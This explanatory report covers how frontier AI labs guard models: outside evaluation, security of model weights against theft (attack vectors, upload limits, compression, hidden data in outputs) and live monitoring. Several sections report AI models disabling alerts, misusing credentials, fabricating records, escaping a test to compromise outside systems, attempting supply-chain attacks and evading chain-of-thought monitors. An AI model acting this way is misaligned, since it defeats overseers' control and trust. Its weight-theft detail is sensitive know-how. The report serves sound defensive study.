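# Third-party evaluation, model security and real-time monitoring at frontier AI labs

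## The three safeguards and where each one acts

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI are the best known. A lab trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and to stay within their instructions, but that training sometimes fails, so the labs add further protections, mainly third-party evaluation, model security and real-time monitoring.

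In third-party evaluation, people outside the lab test its models or examine its safety practices. Model security covers the measures that stop anyone from copying a trained model off the lab's computers. In real-time monitoring, software and sometimes staff check a model while it is in use, so that someone can step in when a user asks for something dangerous or the model does something it should not.

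### Model weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to what the developers want. The research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of a frontier model at terabytes. Labs keep the weights in data centres full of specialised chips, though according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, they sometimes still keep copies on their researchers' own hardware.

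Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to gather the data, do the research or pay for training. The thief still needs enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of its parts. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks it may be possible to work out from them.

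A stolen copy also lacks most of the lab's defences. Filters, account bans and usage logs operate on the lab's servers and are not part of the model file. The weights do include the refusal behaviour that the lab trained into the model, but whoever holds the weights can remove it with further training. The lab also cannot recall the copy. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

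Some developers publish their models' weights. After that, there is no point in guarding the weights, and the developer cannot monitor what other people do with the model on their own machines. For such a model, testing before publication is the only one of the three safeguards that can do much.

Outsiders can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, someone who does this without permission can end up with a model that has similar skills but lacks the original's safeguards. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the outsider uses answers from the lab's own service. The lab has to detect the pattern through monitoring.

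### Misuse, theft and misalignment

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) sorts the risks from models used inside the labs into misuse, misalignment and security, and the same categories apply to public models.

Misuse means that a person with ordinary access asks the model for help with something harmful, such as breaking into a company's network. Theft means that someone takes the model's weights, whether an employee with a valid password or an outsider, up to and including a state intelligence service. Misalignment, as the labs use the word, means that a model acts against its developers' intentions, which can happen without anyone meaning harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent (a model that carries out a task by itself using software tools) that disabled security alerts. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack,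 the workplace chat service, and it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications as well. OpenAI's audits have also found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task, and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

A defence against one danger may be useless against another. A filter on customers' requests does not stop a thief who copies the model's weights. Encrypting the weights does not hinder a customer who asks for malware, and background checks on staff do nothing about a model that already holds working credentials. The categories can overlap. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, that would be both theft and misalignment, and an employee with an unfiltered version of a model can misuse it without breaking in.

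### Thresholds, sandboxes and monitors

Labs decide how much protection a model needs by testing it for particular dangerous abilities. A capability threshold is a level of such an ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the published policies of twelve companies for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found thresholds in nine. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds at that time was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

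OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical level, meaning it creates a new kind of route to severe harm, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where the model can run programs. The isolation should keep the model from reaching the internet or the lab's other systems.

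Monitoring tools differ in what they read. A text classifier is a model whose only job is to label text as harmful or harmless. The lab can run it on a customer's request, the main model's answer or both, and block or flag whatever it labels harmful. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes little compute and reads the main model's activations instead of text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the main model produces as it works, and developers can train a probe to detect patterns in them that tend to accompany bad behaviour. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sets its probes to catch as many risks as possible and accepts some false alarms. An AI model that takes more compute than the probes then reviews the suspect cases.

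That reviewer can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. A plan to cheat may show up there before the model carries it out. This works only as long as the written reasoning reveals such plans, and there are signs that it may not always do so. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its newest models, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

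### One model from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

In the research stage, the lab trains the model partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Many of these tasks involve running code, so the model acts on computers before anyone has put it to use. There are no customers yet to misuse it, but the model could get out of its training environment, or someone could steal a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training.

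OpenAI relies on containment at this stage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news account of the November post, lists sandboxes with limited permissions, virtual machines (simulated computers), network and cloud boundaries, and no live internet access in the environments where OpenAI trains its frontier models. OpenAI also monitors whether misaligned behavior is growing by tracking misalignment flags from one training step to the next, and it uses those flags when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run.

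Outside evaluators have often come in only a week or two before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Evaluators brought in at that point could check the documentation and catch a weak argument while there was still time to stop the run.

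Internal deployment begins when the lab's own staff start using the model. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), this period comes weeks or months before a possible public release. Engineers use the model for programming and AI research, which requires giving it access to other systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI employees can let it reach the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Containment can do less once the model has those permissions, so the company depends more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. At this stage, monitoring is meant to stop the model from bypassing security restrictions or sending sensitive data to unauthorised destinations.

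The model now has roughly the same access as a trusted employee, so security staff have to treat it as a possible insider threat. More people also handle the model. One remedy in RAND's report is to narrow the interface to the model. Most uses don't require free access to the full weights, so a lab can let its staff run the model without letting them copy it.

Outsiders can see an unreleased model only if the company lets them, and rules written around public release may not cover it. Anthropic has said that withholding a model from the public does not in itself make it safe, according to Inc. Russia's summary of an Axios story. During internal deployment, an outside evaluator's job is to prevent a lab from relying on a dangerous model for months, guided only by its own judgement.

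Public release makes misuse a much larger problem, because strangers can now send the model requests in great numbers. Evaluators test the model before release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, if the model proves very capable at hacking or biology, the developer might make it decline certain tasks for the general public, and if it lies or does things nobody assigned, the developer might disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. After release, classifiers check the traffic and the lab can investigate suspicious accounts. Security becomes harder in one respect, because customers expect the service to be online all the time, which limits how far the lab can isolate the machines that hold the weights. Misalignment remains a danger, now in customers' systems and on tasks the lab may never have tried.

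### How the safeguards depend on each other

Evaluation results determine how much security and monitoring a model gets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Citing this evidence and a recent security incident, OpenAI set out plans to secure its research environments and expand chain-of-thought monitoring. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks and, for the first time in a released model, High for AI self-improvement. In passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

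If an evaluation underestimates what a model can do, the protections based on it will be too weak. One cause is poor elicitation, where testers fail to bring out the model's full abilities. Another is evaluation awareness, where the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it.

Monitoring works only while the lab controls the weights, so a theft is worse than a lapse in monitoring. A lab can fix a gap in its monitoring while the model is still on its servers, but it can't apply the fix to a stolen copy. Good monitoring therefore doesn't justify weaker security. RAND has defined five security levels to describe how secure a lab is, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last.

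The lab must also switch its monitors on, which has not always happened in tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models escaped an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could see their full cyber abilities. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors active in those tests, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI*. An evaluation can cause the harm it was meant to measure if security and monitoring do not cover the test itself.

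Outside access has to be secured for much the same reason. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI's assessors may receive, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. A thief would want the checkpoints, and anyone trying to evade the monitors would want to know how they work. Deeper access probably improves evaluation, but it also gives the lab more people and machines to guard. A lab can ease this conflict by letting evaluators run a checkpoint but not download it, though this doesn't protect the information they learn while doing so.

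### Kinds of evidence

Analysts can work out on paper which attacks a defence would have to stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts and, with their help, estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out which attacks on model weights. These estimates rest on expert judgement and cannot show whether a particular lab's defences work.

Controlled tests come closer to that. Researchers know which cases are harmful, so they can count the share that a monitor flags (its recall) and the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake (its false-positive rate). But the results may not apply to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings of the test.

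In an odd instance of this, OpenAI found that models prone to thinking about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one would have expected them to behave better in the tests. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so such scores may be good for comparing models even where they don't accurately predict how often a model will misbehave.

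Records of live use avoid the artificial setting, but they contain only what the monitors detected. Rare failures can take a long time to appear, and when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the model would have done next. OpenAI also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. This search can prove that a failure is possible, but it provides little evidence of how common the failure is.

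Outside inspectors can access sources that no test covers, such as internal records and engineers, but largely on the company's terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms to their evaluators.

Incident reports document safeguards failing under real conditions, but many come from the company concerned, and unnoticed breaches go unreported. Policies and laws record what companies have promised or must do. For example, METR found commitments to protect model weights in eleven of the twelve policies. Finding out whether the companies kept those commitments requires inspections, tests or, in their absence, an incident.

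## How model weights can be stolen and what it takes to stop it

RAND's five security levels come from its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND sorted possible attackers into five classes, listed the ways they could get at a model's weights, asked experts how likely each class was to succeed, and drew up defences to match. Much of the later work on the subject builds on it.

### Attack vectors

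RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. For each one, it looked for evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real system, though not necessarily at an AI company. It also included methods that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely to work, and a few that several experts knew from cases that never became public.

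| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that the victim has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a hidden backdoor in login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
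| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software, distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Evading door controls, armed break-in, military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a supplier's equipment, code or staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired |

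Much of this is familiar to any security team. The break-in at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into. Zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed, are much harder to obtain, but RAND expects capable attackers to hold several at any one time.

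A thief will usually need more than one attack vector. They might use a stolen password to get into the company network and a software flaw to reach the server with the weights, and they would still have to move a very large file out of the building. The defender can stop an attack by blocking any one of its steps, but the attacker has many possible routes. RAND therefore warns against making up for a weakness in one category with extra spending on another, since even excellent software security doesn't protect against a bribed engineer.

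### Classes of attacker and their chances

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), based on the money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access available for an operation. It assumes that each class can do everything the classes below it can.

OC1 covers hobbyist hackers and more experienced ones who attack at random. OC2 covers professionals who make a moderate effort or attack opportunistically. OC3 includes criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, which the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states make their top priority. The same agency can appear in both OC4 and OC5, depending on how badly it wants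 the model.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an OC5 operation as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

RAND's OC3 category includes both employees with valid passwords and foreign ransomware gangs. They have little in common, but RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

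RAND asked its 32 experts to estimate the chances of success by scoring vectors for each class from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Fourteen of them worked at frontier AI companies, eight in senior security jobs. The rest included government security specialists, people from the wider security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND showed them draft scores, collected their objections and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are not true averages, and RAND calls them a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. It disregarded any claim that the record of real attacks contradicted.

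A score is a rough estimate of how likely one operation is to succeed with the vector against an average technology company with only basic security. For example, RAND (2024) said in a press release that an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while a top state operation might have a more than 80% chance. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several steps remain, so these figures are not the chances of stealing the model.

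Each score also covers a single operation, and a well-known lab should expect many. If ten independent attempts each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But a lab with better defences than the average company should do better than the scores suggest.

### The five security levels

A system at a given security level (SL) can probably stop attackers in the class with the same number. RAND is more cautious about SL5, which it defines as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Its benchmark for each level lists the measures it thinks a lab would need at minimum, including all those in the benchmarks for lower levels.

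| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Basic encryption, multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights on servers only, stronger encryption, hardware security keys, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Few storage locations, interfaces that hinder copying, two-person approval, insider-threat programme |
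| SL4 | Standard state operations (OC4) | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | Completely isolated network or special tamperproof devices, armed guards, no unsupervised access |

RAND generally put a measure in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the vector that the measure counters. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company would need to address those eight only if it was worried about states as well as criminals.

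SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good industry practice, applied without gaps. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. From SL3 upwards, the lab has to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access or knowledge. RAND therefore asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4, the lab also stops relying on software for the most critical protections and builds them into hardware.

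RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) works out the middle level in much more detail. It contains 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that high-security organisations commonly use. Entries have blanks for each organisation to fill in. The entry on dual authorisation, for instance, requires two authorised people to approve certain actions and leaves the organisation to decide which ones.

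RAND estimates that a lab could put the controls in place in stages over six to 12 months. Because they are a numbered list in a familiar format, they should be easier for a lab to adopt and for an outsider to check than the 2024 benchmarks. Those were guidelines, and RAND said they were not a compliance regime.

### How the main controls work

A lab must guard every copy of the weights, because a thief needs only the worst-protected one. At SL2, the lab keeps the weights on servers with built-in access control, never on laptops or researchers' own machines, and either prevents stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers, and employees cannot make another copy on their own. Several people, including a key executive such as the head of information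 security, must approve a full copy for a new data centre.

RAND's security levels also limit how many people can access the weights. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limits on the output, 50 may access the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some of the experts insisted that nobody can secure weights unless the number of authorised people drops to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

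**Two-person approval** protects against a single dishonest employee and against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, but not against two people who conspire. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. RAND also requires the lab to prevent anyone from bypassing this rule with an emergency override or by editing the files directly. SL4 adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, between proposing a change and putting it into effect. Without the delay, an attacker in control of several employees' devices could propose and approve a malicious change overnight. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing joint approval with cryptography, so that each person holds only part of the secret that unlocks the action.

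**Hardened interfaces** let staff use the weights without being able to copy them. RAND describes several options for SL3. A lab can restrict staff to functions that its security team has certified, such as sending text to the model and getting text back. The certification has to account for repeated use, since a function that reveals very little each time may reveal everything over thousands of calls. Researchers who need more freedom can run any code in a secure environment that releases only a small amount of data. They can also work freely on an isolated computer in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic storage, though this costs more and is hard to offer to many people at once. Many current tools for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings give full access to the weights and would not qualify under any of these options.

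An **insider-threat programme** starts with background checks on all employees and, for people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems, extensive screening every six months. Colleagues are an important source of warning. According to a US Defense Department report that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. Where it can, RAND prefers rules enforced by software to rules that people have to remember, because people make mistakes. For example, millions of emails meant for US military addresses, which end in .mil, went by mistake to Mali's .ml addresses.

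For SL4, RAND bases employee screening on the US programme for people who work with nuclear weapons, which would mean some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it, but many of its experts considered these ineffective.

**Confidential computing** protects the weights while a chip is using them. A lab can encrypt the weights on disk and on the network, but the chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. The encryption key is created in this environment and stays there. The environment runs only code that the lab has audited and signed, and that code may output only the model's answer. An intruder who took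 over the surrounding server would find only encrypted weights.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next big step, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024 and the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Some of the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs still do not account for physical attacks. Current chips also cannot stop someone from combining permitted operations into a forbidden one that leaks data.

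### Limits on outgoing data

The large size of the weights helps the defender. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that most secrets people try to protect, such as emails or source code, are small, while a frontier model is enormous. If a lab limits how much data can leave its servers, a thief who has taken complete control of those servers still can't get the model out quickly. At SL4, RAND wants the limit built into hardware, for example with low-capacity cables, so that an intruder can't change it by altering software.

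The time to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A one-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second.

That 93-day estimate assumes that the thief takes every bit. RAND warns that a copy with only four bits per weight can still perform decently, that a quarter of some models might be dangerous on its own, and that thieves will probably find other ways to reduce how much they need to take. It advises labs to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that even a factor of ten may be too low. Ordinary compression has to leave a model fast enough to use, but a thief can accept slow decompression and repair the damage with further training, which costs far less than training from scratch.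 Under those conditions, the researchers shrank models by a factor of 16 to 100.

The table applies those factors to the one-terabyte model and to the limits that RAND gives as examples.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full size | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |
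| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5, isolated network) | 20 months | 5 weeks | 6 days |
| 5% of the weights a year (SL4, all connections) | 20 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |
| 1% of the weights a year (SL3, some interfaces) | 100 years | 6 years | 1 year |

At SL5, several people have to review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, although the limit itself looks looser than the one at SL4. The SL3 limit is the tightest in the table, but it covers only researchers who run their own code, whereas the SL4 limit covers every continuous connection to the outside. Even the SL3 limit is easy to undo by accident, because individual quotas add up. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each get a gigabyte of output a month, with quotas for perhaps 50 accounts. Together those accounts could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model.

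A long copying time helps only if someone notices the theft before it ends. According to RAND, most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years, and a slow leak is harder to spot than a sudden burst of traffic. The calculation also covers only theft over the network. A thief who carries off a storage device or a server bypasses the limit, which is why SL4 and SL5 add guards, searches and tamperproof hardware. A lab with several sites has to add up what could leave through all of them.

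Limits also don't help much with small files. Many developers customise a model with a LoRA, a small file of adjustments to an existing model's weights. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* considers a team of about 20 people who normally send out about 0.7 gigabytes a day for work. At that rate, a thief could send out a LoRA of 10 to 200 megabytes in roughly 20 minutes to eight hours.

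Limiting output is harder for a lab with customers, because it has to send out a lot of data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2024 that ChatGPT produced about 100 billion words a day, which is hundreds of gigabytes of text. A limit high enough for that traffic could let a thief send out a whole model in a few days, or sooner if it were compressed. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it.

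A lab can strengthen this defense by giving each site its own lower upload limit, or by compressing its normal text before sending it. If the text takes up a tenth of the space, the lab can set the limit ten times lower. The researcher Roy Rinberg reports that Anthropic has adopted upload limits.

### Weights hidden in a model's answers

Even if other routes for sending data out are blocked, a thief who controls the servers could still hide the weights in the model's ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. A busy service sends out enough text to carry a large amount of hidden data.

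*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), by Rinberg and four co-authors, proposes using a separate server to check that outgoing text is what the model would have produced. To hide data in the text, a thief has to depart from the model's normal choice of words, and the server looks for such departures. The researchers calculate that with this check, a theft that would otherwise take two days would take more than a year.

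The verification server needs little contact with the machines that answer customers, so the lab can run the check without slowing its service much. The lab can also hold back each answer until it passes the check, and have the model generate a new one if it fails. According to the paper, the method cannot protect weights without other defences, and it detects hidden messages but does not prevent them. A lab would also have to keep the intruder out of the verification server.

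*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) continues this line of research. In statistics, an anytime-valid test stays reliable however often someone checks the accumulating data, which suits a service that runs continuously.

If prevention and detection both fail, a watermark in the weights could help the owner show where a stolen copy came from, though it would not get the model back. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* found watermarking the most appealing of the defences it reviewed.

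### The cost of SL4 and SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not believe that a lab could defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state using off-the-shelf products and standard practice. For models in production, it proposed sealed devices that would store the weights and run the model but be physically unable to output the weights. It knew of no such device.

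The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to work out what SL5 would take. Security engineers from frontier labs take part. It published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on what has to be started years ahead, such as buildings and chips.

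In this design the lab trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, weight enclaves contain the machines that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed, so programmers cannot try things out there interactively. Research experiments that the models write and run take place in confined environments outside the enclaves. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

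This could seriously hamper research. Labs may want to spread a training run over several data centres, but the authors concede that this might become infeasible. The only workaround they give, which they call speculative, is for the sites to exchange results once a day by transporting storage media. The network as drafted also has no publicly accessible parts, so a lab could not sell access to these models over the internet. The authors have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research, where they expect a model to be worth more when used inside the company than when sold to customers.

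The buildings would resemble those where governments handle secret intelligence. Entrances have two sets of interlocking doors, wireless devices are forbidden, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Shielding stops radio signals from leaking out, and the power supply has its own protection. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, according to which attackers could reconstruct a small model's architecture from the power consumption of its hardware alone.

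SL4 is costly too. It calls for a security team of about 100 people with a veto over decisions that might weaken security, even commercially important ones. The lab can run only software that has passed a thorough review. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass, because they depend on so much other code. A lab would have to work hard to secure them or build its own. The experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of the cost varied widely.

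A lab that accepts these costs alone could fall behind a less careful competitor, but if it waits, it may not be able to secure its models in time. Arnold points out that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months. He concludes that companies can't be expected to hold off a state by themselves, and wants government-audited data centres for the most dangerous models. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. They also don't know whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links from the most capable states, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in incoming training data.

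The draft does not yet include measures specifically against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out. According to the draft, the defences against states should cover much of that danger. Limits on outgoing data should work the same way whoever does the copying. But a model that does research inside the network would be an unusual insider, because background checks and interviews do not apply to it.

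A lab can protect its weights well and still leave its know-how exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design ideas that make models better. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can give away an important one in a brief conversation. A rival who learns them still has to pay for computing power and training, but may no longer need to steal the weights. RAND lists 44 attack vectors for this kind of theft and again proposes five security levels. It considers these insights harder to protect than weights, though not hopelessly so, and thinks most frontier developers may already be taking the measures at the lower levels.

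### How reliable the estimates are

RAND's experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and the measures in SL1 and SL2. They disagreed much more about state attackers. Opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking SL3 was enough against everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The experts also disagreed more about physical break-ins, supply chains and spies than about ordinary hacking, and nearly all of them were unsure about the AI-specific attacks. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the attackers that most concern the labs with the most capable models.

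More data on past attacks would only partly help. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Counting known cases would therefore underestimate the danger, and RAND thinks its own assessment may be too low for similar reasons. The assessment also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. Weights would be harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use force or legal power against companies. The choice of experts could also have biased the assessment, since almost half worked for companies that would have to pay for the defences, though they also knew the systems best.

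RAND defines SL3 by its result, that criminals and insiders would probably fail to steal the weights. In practice, a lab would claim a level by completing a list of measures, and it could complete the list and still have a vulnerability that nobody thought of. RAND's benchmarks include tests that could find one. At SL3, an elite outside team gets employee credentials, the system's code and substantial funding, and tries to break in. At SL4, a team starts from the server with the weights and looks for any way out. The results of these tests would be better evidence than an expert's score, at least about attackers no more skilled than the testers.

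The scores also describe what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND noted that some attacks might become much more or less feasible over time. If criminals get effective help from AI models that are good at hacking, OC3 attackers may be able to carry out some attacks that the experts thought only states could manage. A lab that built its defences for SL3 would then be less safe than SL3 is supposed to make it.

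## How outside evaluators test a model, and how far the results can be trusted

Outside evaluators help a lab judge how dangerous a model is mainly through controlled tests, in which they give the model a set of tasks and record what it does. People can compare the scores across models, but a score may depend as much on how the test is set up as on the model.

### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

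In a capability test, the evaluator tries to find out the most a model can do, such as how complicated a computer network it can break into. In a safeguard test, the evaluator attacks the model's protections to see whether they hold. In a behaviour test, the evaluator gives the model a chance to do something it shouldn't and counts how often it does. An evaluator measuring hacking ability can tell the model to hack something, but that instruction would spoil a behaviour test, which is meant to show what the model does without being told to.

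Two of the main evaluators belong to governments: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Evaluator | Type of organisation | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Capability, mostly in long software tasks |
| AISI | UK government body | Capability in hacking, biology and chemistry; safeguards; behaviour |
| CAISI | US government body | Capability, including hacking |
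| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Capability in biology |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation | Behaviour, mostly deception and sabotage |
| Gray Swan | Company | Resistance to attacks |

Outside evaluators sometimes work together. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed US models.

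OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from several of these evaluators. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks it had collected earlier to test whether instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, could make it steal data or move money. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

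AISI tested Astra's behaviour in a simulation. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every website and tool, so Astra could not reach anything real. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would attempt a supply-chain attack without being asked, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra engaged in such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

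According to OpenAI, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet. That fell to 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, so the result depended heavily on AISI's wording. The lower figure is reassuring for customers who write careful instructions, but many won't. Astra also often asked for permission, then sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

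Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. In one, a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs.

### Access to the model

An evaluation usually starts with an agreement about what access the evaluator will get. At a minimum, the lab can offer the same interface its customers use. This is enough for testing safeguards, but when the model refuses a request, the evaluator learns little about what the model could have done.

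For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also gave it the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the company's agent software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. AISI can have a developer's classifiers switched off because it is a trusted testing partner. In some hacking tests, AISI has let models use the open internet because a human attacker could use it too.

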